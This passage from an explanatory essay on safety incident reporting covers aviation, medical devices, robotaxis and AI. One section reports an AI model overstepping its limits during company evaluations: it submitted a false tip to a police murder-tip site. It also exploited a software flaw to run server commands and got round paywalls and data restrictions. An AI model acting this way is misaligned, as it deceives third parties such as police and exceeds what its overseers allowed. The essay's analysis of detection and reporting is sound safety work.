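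ASRS warns users not to treat its figures as measures of how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, and others may not know the system exists. The number of reports about a hazard is therefore at best a minimum for how often it occurs.

To get proper incident rates, NASA commissioned telephone interviews with about 24,000 pilots in the early 2000s. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring had recorded. Part of the difference may be double counting, because two pilots on the same flight could each mention the same event. NASA at first refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines.

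### Airspeed failures before Air France 447

Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, several organisations had received reports of the fault that set off the accident. Airbus later identified 32 events between 2003 and the crash in which ice had probably blocked at least two of the airspeed probes on an A330 or A340 jet. More than half had happened since the start of 2008.

According to the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, the reports led to action on the probes, though slowly. In September 2007, Airbus recommended a newer model, mainly to keep out rainwater, but left the choice to airlines. Air France began to have failures at cruising altitude in May 2008 and asked Airbus about them. Airbus replied that the newer probe had not been designed for ice crystals. In spring 2009, after tests suggested that the newer probe might help anyway, Air France decided to fit it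 throughout the fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and the plane that crashed still had the old model. Europe's aviation regulator had also reviewed such failures but not made replacement compulsory.

Replacing the probes sooner might not have saved the flight, because planes with the newer probe had also lost their airspeed readings. After the crash, the regulator required airlines to use another manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions.

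The aircraft's safety assessment assumed that when the airspeed readings failed, crews would recognise the failure and follow the procedure for flying without reliable airspeed. More importantly, when the BEA examined 13 of the earlier events, it found that crews had often not done so. In those events the readings came back within minutes and everyone landed safely. The BEA's final report in 2012 said that one factor behind the accident was that the "feedback mechanisms" of everyone involved had failed to reveal that crews were repeatedly not applying the procedure.

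The airline and the manufacturer seem to have classified the events too narrowly. They treated them mainly as a problem with a part, so engineers worked on the part. If the reports had also established which procedure each crew used, the events would have concerned the people who train pilots. The BEA recommended that analysis of the human side of such events be compulsory, that the quality of pilots' reports be improved and that more of those reports reach manufacturers.

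It is less certain that better reporting would have prevented this crash. None of the earlier crews had held the nose up until the plane stalled, so a review of their flights might have led to more training in the procedure without preparing crews for the stall over the Atlantic.

### Mandatory schemes

ASRS depends on people choosing to report. Several newer schemes require companies to do so.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
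|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, and makers of driver-assistance systems, to the US road regulator, NHTSA | A crash with the system in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds | Five days for serious crashes, such as those involving a death, hospital treatment or an airbag; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles with over $1,000 of damage |
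| US medical device reporting, manufacturers | Manufacturers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US medical device reporting, hospitals | Hospitals to the manufacturer, and to the FDA as well after a death | A death or serious injury | Ten working days |
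| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI to national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the event, so a company can avoid triggering them by not looking for problems. In the earlier hospital example, nobody compared the diabetes program's predictions with what happened to patients, so no deadline would have started. Article 72 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The provider will often depend on the hospital for that data, and the Act also requires the hospital to tell the provider about serious incidents.

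Article 73 has large exceptions. For AI in medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. Neither article applies directly to cars. The main requirements for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how fully providers report.

The American schemes have a poor record. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. A few years later, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Everhart and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2025, examined more than four million manufacturers' reports and found that 71 per cent had arrived within 30 days. About 14 per cent were late, and the rest lacked usable dates. Babic and colleagues studied reports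 about some 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety. The reporting form was designed for broken parts, so it is poorly suited to software that works as designed but is less accurate for some patients.

For cars, the main difficulty is that many crashes go unreported to manufacturers. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. NHTSA also warns that the published crash counts are not adjusted for how far each company's vehicles travel, so they are not a fair way to rank companies.

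A company can also report on time but leave out what matters. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for filing a false report.

Of these schemes, only device reporting covers malfunctions that hurt nobody. A robotaxi that drives through a group of road workers without touching anyone has not crashed, so the Standing General Order does not require a report.

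### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in November 2026 involved this kind of event. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes recall documents that list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and a car that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

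The DMV had dealt with similar incidents on 18 May, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports had led to restrictions and corrective action. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Waymo then recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs. People had therefore detected, reported and acted on the hazard, but it was back by October. The correction may not have worked, or it may have worked for closed ramps but not for closed lanes. The second possibility is a reason to define a hazard broadly when checking a correction, because cars could pass a test on obeying ramp signs and still fail to stay away from road workers.

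It is unclear how fast the DMV acted. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the entry of three cars into a closure on Route 101 to 5 November, six days before the ban. The recall documents list three incidents on 9 November that may be the same event, and if so the DMV took only two days. Both would be quick for a regulator. The DMV could act quickly because it controls Waymo's permission to operate and did not first have to find out what was wrong with the software. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, so the company has to supply the confirmation that was missing after May.

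The federal process was slower and covered the whole country. Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. The recall for closed lanes had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's signals before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

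Software updates let a company correct a whole fleet before the public has heard of the problem. This protects people sooner, but the company may also assume the problem is solved once it has installed the update. In November NHTSA began to examine whether an update from late 2025 had worked as intended and made Waymo's cars wait for stopped school buses. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

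Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if this is true, the figure does not measure how the cars handle closed lanes, because none of the 11 incidents was a crash. To judge how serious the incidents were, a regulator would need to know how many lane closures the cars encountered. Eleven failures in 50 closures would be much more alarming than 11 in 50,000. Total mileage would be a poor substitute, since most miles contain no closure.

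Bystanders also provide information about Waymo's cars. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that another driver filmed the car that tried to pass the highway patrol, and that the video spread on social media. Bystanders' videos over-represent strange events in busy places, but a company cannot decide which of them the public sees.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

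At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company found the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

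The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the notification to notice what its model had done, and the other nine to tell the police. Quicker detection would therefore have helped much more than quicker notification. A person supervising the model could have stopped the message only by seeing it before the model sent it.

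The police had a record of the event too. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found it only after Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter saved detectives' time, but it also made it unlikely that anyone would ask who had sent the tip. If the model had written a more convincing tip, the police might have discovered the problem sooner, but only by investigating a false lead in a murder case.

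Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Random web pages often contain forms that reach real people, so somebody could have foreseen the general problem, if not this particular form. The people who wrote the instructions and decided to run the exercise on live websites are responsible for the gap.

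*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the tip as an example of submitting a sensitive form. Other kinds of behaviour it covers include exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting round restrictions on paid or protected data. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That describes evading a paywall better than it describes the tip, since the instructions had put no obstacle in the way of submitting a form. The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which may reduce persistence. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This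 protects outsiders from mistakes in those evaluations even when the instructions have gaps, but not from mistakes in other internal use.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. Its report leaves out the affected organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police commented publicly, so outsiders can compare two accounts of that case. For most of the other cases, they have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the effects were minimal.

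### Protecting reporters and answering to the public

A passenger might reasonably object to a scheme that lets a pilot report her own dangerous mistake without being publicly named or losing her licence. Confidentiality keeps her identity from the people she endangered. It can also conceal repeated mistakes, because analysts who have removed the names cannot tell whether the same pilot has made the mistake before.

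ASRS limits these drawbacks by excluding accidents and crimes. If a plane crashes, investigators and the victims' families can pursue the crew as they could without the scheme. The public mainly gives up the chance to punish people for unintentional mistakes that hurt nobody, most of which it would never have heard about. The Danish figures suggest that this is a worthwhile trade-off. Before 2001, Danish passengers had a theoretical right to hold controllers to account for every near miss, but controllers reported only about 15 a year.

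Under the principle that EU aviation law calls "just culture", organisations should not punish staff for acts and decisions that match their training and experience, but they need not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. This standard would protect a safety driver who reports that her attention drifts after an hour, but not one who streams a television programme at the wheel. Many cases fall between these two, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who judges them matters more than where the limit of acceptable conduct is set. The van operator will probably report less if her own manager, rather than an independent panel, decides whether her late braking was negligent.

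Companies have a weaker claim to confidentiality than individuals such as pilots, whose mistakes analysts can learn from without knowing their names. A regulator has to know which company is responsible for a fleet's software to get it corrected. Companies also have lawyers and hold most of the evidence. When the FDA let manufacturers file some reports in a database that the public could not see, doctors lost information they could have used. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions were reported to the hidden database. The FDA then ended the programme and released the data.

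The best argument for protecting companies from publicity is that it may harm the ones that look hardest for problems. Anthropic drew criticism for a message that the police would probably never have noticed, and a company that never searched its records would have avoided this. But secrecy would have left Philadelphia unaware that its website had received a false tip. It would be better to require every company to search, as Article 72 will for high-risk systems in the EU, and to reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. The fines against Cruise, for example, punished what the company left out of its reports, not the collision. It is uncertain whether such penalties make other companies more candid, because the Danish evidence concerns individual controllers, who did not answer to shareholders.

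A single report can serve both purposes if different people see different parts of it. The van's operator could send her account to an independent body that removes her name before passing it to the engineers, while the company publishes its rate of late alerts under its own name. Keeping her anonymous would be harder in a small firm, where a manager who knows the date and route can easily work out who was on shift.
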